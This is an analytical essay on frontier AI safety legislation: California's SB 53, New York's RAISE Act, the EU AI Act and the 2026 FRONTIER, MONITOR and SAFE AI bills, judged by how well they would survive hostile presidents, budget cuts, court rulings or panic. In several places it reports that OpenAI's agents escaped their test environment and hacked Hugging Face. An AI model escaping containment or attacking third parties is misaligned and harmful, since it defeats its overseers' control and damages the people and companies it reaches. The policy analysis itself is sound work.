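In July 2025 the bill's sponsor, Scott Wiener, rewrote a smaller bill, SB 53, around that advice. The tech industry lobbied to weaken it further (Winshell, 2025, *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*). Late amendments also reduced the number of employees its whistleblower provisions protect (Winshell, 2025, *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*). Newsom signed the bill that September, less than three months after the U.S. Senate had rejected a moratorium on state AI laws.

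California's AI safety law requires large developers to publish a safety framework and explain how they manage catastrophic risks, those that could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. According to an analysis for the California Assembly, the law sets no particular standard for what they disclose. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* explains that developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within fifteen days, or within 24 hours if the public is in imminent danger.

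This restraint won SB 53 some unexpected support. *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*, from the libertarian Reason Foundation, praises it for choosing disclosure over technical requirements and approval before release. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the conservative AEI, calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for such a fast-changing technology. A deregulating government will find it harder to isolate a law that people sceptical of regulation defend.

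But the law failed an early test. Pho reports that when OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment and hacked Hugging Face in 2026, California said the incident fell below the reporting threshold. The law generally counts a developer's loss of control over a model as a critical incident only if it causes death or injury. Wiener told Pho that Newsom should have signed the original bill.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), from the Carnegie Endowment, is the fullest study of how California has carried out SB 53. It presents the law as a way out of a dilemma: acting too early may entrench bad rules, while waiting may leave people exposed. The law is meant to produce evidence for later policies. Much depends on officials' early decisions, including which companies to cover, how much detail to require in the frameworks, and how to sort incident reports. Ziosi and colleagues want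 California to collect more information on serious incidents, improve its capacity to evaluate models, and prepare for AI systems that could automate AI research.

The study is sympathetic to the law, and its lead writer, Scott Singer, also worked on the expert report behind the law, but it concedes in its recommendations that the "verify" half is still weak. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) reports that Newsom ordered state agencies in September 2026 to speed up two newer laws on AI auditing and to advise him on mandatory checks. On 15 November the attorney general sued OpenAI, alleging that it had knowingly developed and tested advanced models without adequate safeguards (California Attorney General's Office, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026), and a President can't order him to drop the case.

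### New York builds an office

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. After lobbying from the tech industry, Governor Kathy Hochul asked for a milder version. She signed the original bill in return for lawmakers' promise to amend it in 2026, according to Ha (2025), in *New York Governor Kathy Hochul signs RAISE Act to regulate AI safety*. She signed it in December, days after Trump had ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws.

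The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. It also creates a regulatory office called DIGIT inside the state's Department of Financial Services. Governor Hochul announced the office's first full-time employee only in September 2026, according to Spangler's *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (2026). DIGIT opened registration for large developers on 10 November. A week later the state's attorney general set up a separate unit to enforce the Act, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

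Large developers must also pay for the state's oversight, which protects DIGIT's income against federal cuts, although New York's legislature could still change the arrangement. The Trump administration has tried to use federal money against other states' AI policies by making some infrastructure funds depend on how a state regulates AI.

States could make one another's laws more useful by sharing what they learn. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) suggests that states exchange confidential safety reports through an existing platform for financial regulators. If one state closed its office, officials elsewhere would still have the reports it had shared.

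Both laws have been easier to preserve than they might have been, because they were mild when they passed and the federal government was more worried about frontier models by the autumn of 2026. Neither has yet faced several years of sustained opposition from Washington.

### How European duties reach American companies

The EU's AI Act applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company is based. An American developer must appoint a representative in the EU and document how it built the model. If the model counts as a systemic risk, which the law presumes above a set amount of training computation, the developer must also assess and reduce the dangers, secure the model and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover. A company with $20 billion in revenue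 could be fined up to $600 million, far more than either state's maximum fine for a single violation.

The European and American rules reinforce each other because they have similar requirements. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds an emerging consensus, despite federal hostility, on making developers adopt and publish safety frameworks. A developer that has written a framework for the EU can reuse much of it in California and New York. Repealing one of the laws would then save it little, so it has less reason to lobby for repeal.

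Developers can escape the European rules by withholding a model from Europe, as Meta did with some models in 2024. The incident reports go to European officials, who may not share them with Americans. The US government can also put pressure on the EU. In August 2025 Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules he thought discriminated against American companies.

### Laws that "fail gracefully"

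Asterisk's *AI policy must fail gracefully* argues that lawmakers should plan for a President who won't enforce AI law, just as aircraft designers plan for the loss of an engine. The article proposes moving some powers and expertise out of the executive branch.

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act is a bill with support from both parties. Most existing protections apply to people who report a violation of the law, but few laws cover AI, so an engineer who sees a model show dangerous abilities in testing may have nothing illegal to report. The bill would also protect employees who report what they reasonably believe is a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security.

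If the company fired the engineer, she would first complain to the Department of Labor. If the department had made no final decision after 180 days, she could take the company to federal court herself. So if she complained on 1 March, a hostile department could delay her case only until late August. It could still rush out a badly reasoned rejection before then, but it would have to defend that decision publicly.

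This would help keep information flowing when regulators stop asking for it. It would not make the company fix the danger, because the lawsuit would be about how the company treated the engineer.

Asterisk's second example is technical staff for other branches and levels of government. Congress could revive its Office of Technology Assessment or create a similar office. It could also fund a network of experts to help state attorneys general, state regulators and courts evaluate AI products. Asterisk concedes that the network would probably need a Democratic President and at least one Democratic chamber of Congress.

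The article would base this network at the FTC, which now looks like a mistake because, after *Trump v. Slaughter*, the network would depend on the President it was meant to guard against. A group of universities or an organisation run by the states would be safer, particularly if it had several years' funding in advance.

Asterisk accepts that spreading out authority would also slow a future administration with good policies, but considers the risk worth taking while nobody knows how AI should be governed. This argument is reasonable for expertise and whistleblowing, which stop nobody from acting. It is less convincing for the power to block a model, because a slow or divided government could do real harm in an emergency.

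### Would anyone lobby to keep AI rules?

Auditors are the most obvious candidates, since a compulsory audit would give them a steady income. But California's two new laws do not require developers to hire them. One creates a voluntary scheme for government-approved auditors, whose work a court may consider if somebody later sues the developer. The other makes AI auditors register from 2029. The profession could remain small for years, and auditors would depend on the developers who pay them.

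Reliable incident reports and common safety standards would help insurers price policies. Insurers lobbied to renew the terrorism insurance programme, but in 2025 some large insurers were uncertain about AI and asked regulators to let them exclude claims related to it. An insurer that doesn't cover AI has little reason to defend an AI safety rule. A law requiring developers to carry insurance might give it a reason.

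The large developers are divided. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, and Lawfare notes that the law formalised practices Anthropic and a few others already followed. A developer in that position loses little by obeying the law and gains when its rivals have to obey it too. Greg Brockman of OpenAI and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz instead gave money to Leading the Future, a political fund that began with $100 million and was expected to target supporters of AI safety laws.

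Even developers that accept the duties might prefer to owe them to one national regulator instead of several states. They would then support the rule but not the state law that contains it.

### Should states give up their powers for a federal standard?

That preference makes a bargain possible. Congress would impose safety duties on frontier developers and, in return, override some state AI laws. In *A Preemption Deal Worth Making*, Leicht urged safety advocates to accept such a deal before the 2026 midterm elections. He expected jobs and child safety to dominate AI politics as voters paid more attention. Groups focused on those issues had helped defeat the moratorium on state laws, but Leicht doubted they would make sacrifices for rules on frontier models. A well-funded lobby could easily get the frontier provisions removed from a large bill about something else.

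Leicht thought copying SB 53 into federal law would be too little in return. He wanted at least some light testing before release, or basic regulation of the companies themselves. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) supports him on this point. SB 53 gives officials no emergency powers, and ARI argues that a federal law would need to let experts plan for and respond to an imminent catastrophe.

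The hacking incidents of 2026 partly undercut Leicht's forecast, because they made frontier safety a political issue in its own right. He was right that Congress would find it hard to act. In June, a House member from each party released a draft bill that would make large developers address and disclose catastrophic risks. It would also stop states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models," according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*.

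State laws are a weaker backup for one another than they appear, because Congress can override them all at once. This weakens the main argument against a bargain, which is that it removes the backup. Suppose California, New York and Illinois each have a 20 per cent chance of dropping their law within ten years. If those risks are independent, the chance that all three do so is 0.8 per cent. Adding a 25 per cent chance that Congress overrides all three raises the chance of having no state law left to almost 26 per cent, and having ten states instead of three would barely reduce it. Congress cannot repeal the European law, however. If that law also has an independent 20 per cent chance of lapsing, the chance of losing all four is about 5 per cent.

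Safety advocates who refuse every deal might still lose the state laws and get nothing in return. But if they accept a deal that replaces state laws with a federal duty, a hostile President could decline to enforce that duty while the states remained barred from acting.

Congress could reduce that danger by setting a national standard and letting the states enforce it. The Dodd-Frank Act allows state attorneys general to sue many companies under federal consumer finance law, so they can take up cases that the CFPB drops. An AI law written this way would give developers a single set of duties, which states could enforce even if an administration refused to. Developers would probably resist it, since they want preemption partly to reduce the number of prosecutors who can bring cases against them.

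A national standard could also restrain a state that overreacts. StateScoop's *New York's RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026) reports that supporters of a second RAISE Act want powers that could limit the computing resources AI companies use. CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* (2026) reports that California's attorney general and a state senator have proposed "speed limits" on AI development. Because developers usually build one model for the whole country, a badly designed limit in either state could affect all fifty. Congress could reserve for itself the power to halt or slow development and still leave states free to demand reports, protect whistleblowers and investigate accidents.

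## How would the frontier AI laws and bills of 2026 fare in the next reversal?

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three serious bills on frontier AI before Congress in early December 2026. Representative Lori Trahan had revised her FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff had introduced the MONITOR Act, and three House members had released a draft of the SAFE AI Act. Each would create a regulator inside the Commerce Department and let the government block a dangerous model, and none would override stronger state laws. The July version of Trahan's bill would have stopped states from adding to their rules on the same subjects.

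### The FRONTIER Act in July

Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote the first version with Jay Obernolte, a California Republican. It grew out of the Great American AI Act, their June discussion draft with the three-year preemption clause. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group complained the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework anyone had proposed, but thought the preemption made it harmful on balance.

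Seven weeks later, on 23 July, the two sponsors introduced the frontier provisions as a separate bill, which *Congress moves at tech pace* describes as fast for Congress on any subject. Two more members of each party joined them, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). The bill covered any company that had trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and imposed more obligations on larger companies. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out three tiers.

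| Developer | Size over the past 36 months | Duties added at this tier |
|---|---|---|
| Any frontier developer | No minimum | Publish a report on each new model, and tell the regulator about critical safety incidents |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion | Publish and follow a safety framework, and pay for a yearly audit |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion | Hire a private verifier, licensed by the regulator, to assess its safety continuously |

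A company had to meet both financial conditions, so the bill had the same gap as California's. Well-funded labs with nothing yet to sell would have faced only the lightest duties.

A verifier that found an "imminent catastrophic risk" had 72 hours to refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary, who could then suspend the model. A provisional order expired after 45 days and a final one after 90, and the Secretary could renew a final order only with a fresh finding. The developer could demand a hearing, where the Secretary had to justify the order, and could then go to court. No other federal official could restrict a frontier model on the same grounds. That clause might have prevented a repeat of the export controls on Anthropic, although an administration could have avoided it by citing a different reason, such as keeping technology from foreigners.

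Developers that broke the reporting or verification rules faced fines of up to $1 million per violation per day. State attorneys general who signed up to receive the reports could enforce those rules alongside the federal government. A month-long breach could therefore have cost $30 million, compared with New York's maximum of $1 million for a first violation.

The regulator was much less secure. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that the bill created the post of Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security in a single line of its definitions and gave the Under Secretary 180 days to write most of the rules. The Commerce Secretary would have appointed this official without a Senate vote. The U.S. House text of the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) let the Under Secretary raise the thresholds but not lower them. An official who raised the compute threshold enough to exempt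 everybody would have had to defend that in court, because the bill required the thresholds to cover models that present catastrophic risk. But developers keep matching old abilities with less computation, so a threshold that can only go up will miss a growing number of dangerous models.

The bill set uniform national standards and barred states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on transparency, auditing or incident reporting for catastrophic risks from frontier models. Trahan's office gave the California, New York and Illinois laws as examples of the target, so it was unclear how much of them would have survived. The sponsors wanted to avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, the advocacy group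 Americans for Responsible Innovation objected to the preemption and to the lack of any route for whistleblowers.

### From a ceiling to a floor

Opinion in Congress then moved quickly. In August, after OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, Suhas Subramanyam, one of the bill's Democratic cosponsors, asked for new language on containing models (Kelley, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, 2026). By September members had introduced dozens of AI bills (Bullis, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, 2026). That month Senate negotiators were discussing a legal duty of care for AI companies and a federal power to block unsafe models. Their draft still overrode state laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

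On 19 November Trahan outlined a revised FRONTIER Act that set a federal minimum and left states free to go further. It also added a category of catastrophic risk, recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system trains a more powerful successor by itself (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *Policy can still work on short timelines*, 2026). The same day, Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, released the outline of the SAFE AI Act. Jacobs calls it "a floor – not a ceiling" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service.

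| | FRONTIER, July | FRONTIER, revised | MONITOR | SAFE AI draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who tests or assesses** | Private verifiers | Private verifiers | Private verifiers | Government evaluators placed inside the companies |
| **Power to block** | Emergency orders of 45 and 90 days | Government may block dangerous models | No release without approval | Commerce Secretary may block a release or order an emergency halt |
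| **Federal safety standards** | Minimum contents for companies' own frameworks | None that bind | Developers need a licence for each advanced model | Models must meet standards set by the government |
| **State laws** | No new state duties on the same subjects | Stronger laws stand | Stronger laws stand | Stronger laws stand |
| **Lead sponsors** | One from each party | A Democrat | A Democrat | Two Democrats and a Republican |

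The SAFE AI draft goes furthest. Evaluators would test a model before the company used it internally, as well as before release. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against third parties, so a company hacked by an AI agent might be able to recover its losses. The federal testing centre, formerly the AI Safety Institute, could make developers set and obey "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" and keep a specified amount of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let the centre ban fully automated AI research.

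The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost as soon as SAFE became law, but most of the bill's other duties would start 18 months later. If a president signed it after 20 July 2027, those duties would begin after the next inauguration. A new administration could then cancel requirements before any company had spent much on meeting them, as the EPA did with the chemical accident rule in 2019. The July FRONTIER Act gave large developers one year to publish a framework and arrange an audit, so a president would have until January 2028 to sign it for those deadlines to fall before the inauguration.

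Several questions that affect durability remain open. Hashim and colleagues do not report how any of the three bills would fund its regulator, whether members of the public could sue a regulator that missed its deadlines, whether any part would expire, or what would bring a model under MONITOR or SAFE. The July FRONTIER Act required a review of the rules on safety frameworks every year and of the thresholds every two years, and kept the rules in force during the reviews. Beyer said in November that the sponsors of SAFE were still asking experts to comment on the text, so there was time to settle these points.

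### Four shocks

The table rates how each bill, if it became law, would fare under four shocks. In the first, a president who dislikes the law takes office in January 2029 and fills the top posts with people who share that view. In the second, the regulator loses three quarters of its staff, as CISA's chemical security programme did in a single year. In the third, a court strikes down the law's most important power. In the fourth, an AI system helps cause an accident that kills dozens of people, and frightened officials use every power they have. The table also covers California's SB 53 and the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. The ratings are rough, because the final texts could change several of them.

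| | Hostile president | Budget cut | Adverse court ruling | Panic after an accident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **FRONTIER, revised** | Weak: officials can refuse to license serious verifiers | Fair: private firms do most of the testing | Fair: state laws remain as a backup | Fair, if emergency orders still expire |
| **MONITOR** | Weak: officials can approve everything | Weak: applications pile up | Weak: developers may claim a right to publish | Very weak: officials can stop every release by not deciding |
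| **SAFE AI draft** | Fair: liability survives, but officials can ignore the limits on growth | Very weak: the government has too few testers | Fair: the draft states its boldest powers openly | Weak: officials can freeze development as well as release |
| **SB 53** | Fair: a president needs Congress or a court to remove it | Strong: it needs few state staff | Weak: publication duties may violate free speech | Fair: legislators can tighten it, but must vote |
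| **EU AI Act, general-purpose rules** | Fair: a US president cannot repeal them but can threaten tariffs | Fair: duties remain, with fewer checks | Strong: losing one case leaves the duties in place | Fair: the Commission can cover more models quickly |

The Supreme Court's ruling in *Trump v. Slaughter* barely weakens the three federal bills, because a regulator inside the Commerce Department already answers to the President. That makes a hostile president the biggest danger to the FRONTIER Act. The largest developers could hire a verifier only if the department had licensed one, so an administration could weaken verification by licensing no one, or only lenient firms. Under the July text, state attorneys general could sue developers but couldn't license verifiers. The duties to publish a framework and report incidents would hold up better, provided the revision still lets states enforce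 them. A default rule could also protect verification, such as one accepting any state-approved verifier if the department had licensed none by its deadline.

MONITOR would be most dangerous in a panic. Officials who wanted to stop all new models after an accident could simply stop approving applications, without issuing an order or proving that any particular model was unsafe. A president with a grudge against one company could block its models the same way. Under the July FRONTIER Act, by contrast, the Secretary had to make a written finding and start again after 90 days. MONITOR could set a deadline for each decision, but Congress would have to choose what happens when the regulator misses it. If a missed deadline lets the model go ahead, an understaffed office will let dangerous models through, just as the EPA could let through dangerous new chemicals before 2016.

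CSIS recalls that OpenAI openly argued for licensing during the first wave of alarm about AI. Hashim and colleagues think MONITOR would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. Formal rules would help a developer that now waits for approval under a secret framework, but they would also make the practice much harder for a later government to abandon, whether or not it had worked.

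The SAFE draft depends most on public money. Suppose it placed 20 evaluators in each of five companies, or 100 in all. A cut as deep as CISA's would leave about 24, or roughly five per company. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), which comments on a different blueprint, warns that a gate before release is only as strong as the testing centre's capacity. It also suggests that, with only about five frontier laboratories, government testing could be faster and more independent than a private market built from scratch. Both points are persuasive. SAFE would probably test models better than the other bills when funding is ample and worse after deep cuts, unless developers paid a fee that went straight to the evaluators.

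Other parts of SAFE would hold up better without a willing regulator. If the final text lets injured people sue developers, courts could hear those cases whoever ran the Commerce Department. A reluctant regulator could much more easily neglect the limits on the growth of capabilities, because the draft allows the testing centre to impose them but does not require it to. Those limits might still hold up fairly well if challenged in court, because judges have become reluctant to find sweeping powers in vague statutes and the draft names this power explicitly.

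A court could strike down SB 53's publication duties under the First Amendment. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked part of a California law that made social media companies report how they moderated hate speech, disinformation and similar content, finding that it probably forced them to speak on controversial subjects. AI developers could make the same argument against having to publish their safety frameworks. California would have a decent reply, since a description of safety tests is closer to ordinary product information than an opinion about hate speech is. The duty to report incidents confidentially to the state would probably survive even if a court struck down the duty to publish. The federal bills' publication duties face the same First Amendment risk.

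The European rules are most exposed to pressure from Washington. The Commission enforces the duties on general-purpose models, and it alone can propose changing them. If it decided that a trade dispute mattered more than enforcement, it could enforce them leniently against American developers while drafting a postponement like the one it drafted for the high-risk duties in 2025. The Parliament and the member states would have to approve the postponement, but they have no vote on whether the Commission investigates a particular company.

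Leaving state laws in place probably did more for the federal bills' durability than any other change since July. Suppose a federal reporting duty has a 60 per cent chance of still working in 2032, and a state duty on the same subject has a 70 per cent chance. If the federal law blocks the state duty, the public has a 60 per cent chance of being protected. If the federal law allows both duties and their risks are independent, the chance that at least one works is 1 − (0.4 × 0.3), or 88 per cent. The true gain is smaller, because a government that guts the federal duty is likely to attack the state one as well. If judges had struck down the July bill's duties but left its preemption clause in place, states could not have filled the gap.

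### Getting a bill past the President

All these bills will die when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and their sponsors will have to introduce them again. The July FRONTIER Act was still in the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Hashim and Irwin (2026) described a fear among Democrats in *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* that Republicans would push through their own bill between the November elections and the new year. No such bill had passed by early December.

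Democrats take control of Congress in January. Senator Maria Cantwell, who is in line to chair the Senate Commerce Committee, has published an AI safety framework that includes a federal role in testing, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026). If her party has 52 senators and 225 House members, and all of them support a bill, Democrats would still need eight Republican senators to end a filibuster. To override a veto, they would need 15 Republicans in the Senate and 65 in the House.

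Trump opposed federal legislation as recently as September, so he might well veto a bill. But his administration has asked developers to hold back models, and a bill that confirmed its power to do so might appeal to him. Some Republicans in Congress are also becoming more open to legislation. Brett Guthrie, who chairs the Energy and Commerce Committee, said in October that he supported a "kill switch" for models that "go rogue". An emergency power may therefore be easier to pass than routine testing or liability. But it would be a mistake to pass it alone, because officials with no incident reports or testers would find it hard to know when to use it.

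Sponsors have to decide how much to give up for Republican votes. Suppose a strong, partisan bill has a 20 per cent chance of becoming law and, if it does, a 50 per cent chance of surviving the next hostile government. A weaker, bipartisan bill has a 50 per cent chance of passing and an 80 per cent chance of surviving. The strong bill then has a 10 per cent chance of being in force afterwards, compared with 40 per cent for the weaker one, so the strong bill is the better choice only if it would do more than four times as much good.

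The historical evidence that bipartisan laws survive better is only modest. The bipartisan 2016 chemical safety amendments have held up fairly well, but so has much of the Affordable Care Act, which only Democrats voted for. Maltzman and Shipan also found that Congress amended laws sooner when broad coalitions had passed them. A stronger reason to want Republican votes is that a bill probably won't become law without them.

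The FRONTIER Act shows how strengthening a bill can make bipartisan support harder to keep. In July it had three sponsors from each party. When Trahan turned its national standard into a minimum, Obernolte did not formally join her, although she says they are still talking. Republicans who want a single set of rules, as the industry does, gain less from a bill that lets states set stricter ones.

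A weak law could also prevent stronger regulation later, because Congress might consider the subject settled. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, gave this warning about a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers, which Politico published in October. Hashim called the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. The worry is well founded if a weak law also overrides the states, since Dodd-Frank's rule on bankers' pay shows how long Congress can leave unfinished work alone. A weak law that leaves state powers intact does less damage, because California can keep adding its own requirements.

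California may well do so. A report commissioned by Governor Newsom and published on 18 November recommended giving the state power to cap recursive self-improvement and to shut down systems in an emergency. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to work with legislators on the recommendations from January. Hashim and colleagues consider the states the best hope for fast action, though they give Congress odds "far from zero". In a panic, a state shutdown order would raise the same problems as a federal one, so the legislature could borrow the time limits and hearings in the July FRONTIER Act.

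The next reversal could also be towards stricter regulation. A poll for the newsletter Transformer in December found that voters want the next president to back a slowdown in AI. If a candidate wins in 2028 on that promise, their administration will inherit whatever powers Congress has created, and SAFE would give it the most.

### Are the bills premature or heavy-handed?

Sceptics can point out that much of what the bills require doesn't exist yet. Nobody has an agreed measure of how fast a model's capabilities are growing, so a regulator would have to invent one before capping the rate. Few private verifiers have the staff to assess a frontier developer. Koonin's doubt that any government can restrain development for long applies to SAFE's limits on growth, and a developer that obeyed them could fall behind a foreign rival. Licensing delays useful models along with dangerous ones, and established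 companies with large legal departments can cope with it better than newcomers.

Supporters of the July bill shared some of these doubts. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, who favours a competitive market of verifiers, said that "trying to write the perfect rules and freezing them in place won't work", according to Capitol Releases. The right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation called the bill unusually promising and noted that it generally preserved states' authority over how people deploy and use AI. Scott Franklin, a Republican cosponsor, stressed that the bill covered only a handful of companies. A start-up that had spent less than $1 billion on AI would not have needed an audit, which answers the complaint about newcomers fairly well. The complaint about delay still stands, because nearly everybody who uses advanced AI depends on those few companies.

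Schiff replies to the charge that Congress is acting too soon by arguing that it waited too long on social media. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff 2026), he adds that the biggest AI companies are asking for regulation. Jacobs argues that no industry gets to police itself, and that AI companies are writing their own rules while their models break out of test environments. Maloy makes the more conservative case that developers of the most powerful systems should be able to show "they've done their homework" before those systems are widely used, and that Utah should be free to set its own safeguards.

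The comparison with social media shows that delay can do harm, but not that licences or growth limits would work. The hacking incidents are better evidence, because they happened to companies that already had safety frameworks and their own testers. They make a clearer case for outside checks and compulsory incident reports than for a cap on progress.

SAFE's 18-month delay gives officials time to develop tests before anybody has to pass them, which seems to answer the sceptics, but it also lets opponents cancel the duties before they start. The sponsors could avoid most of this problem by starting the duties at different times. A developer needs no new science to report that its model hacked another company, so that duty could begin within weeks, while the standards that depend on unfinished tests could take effect later.
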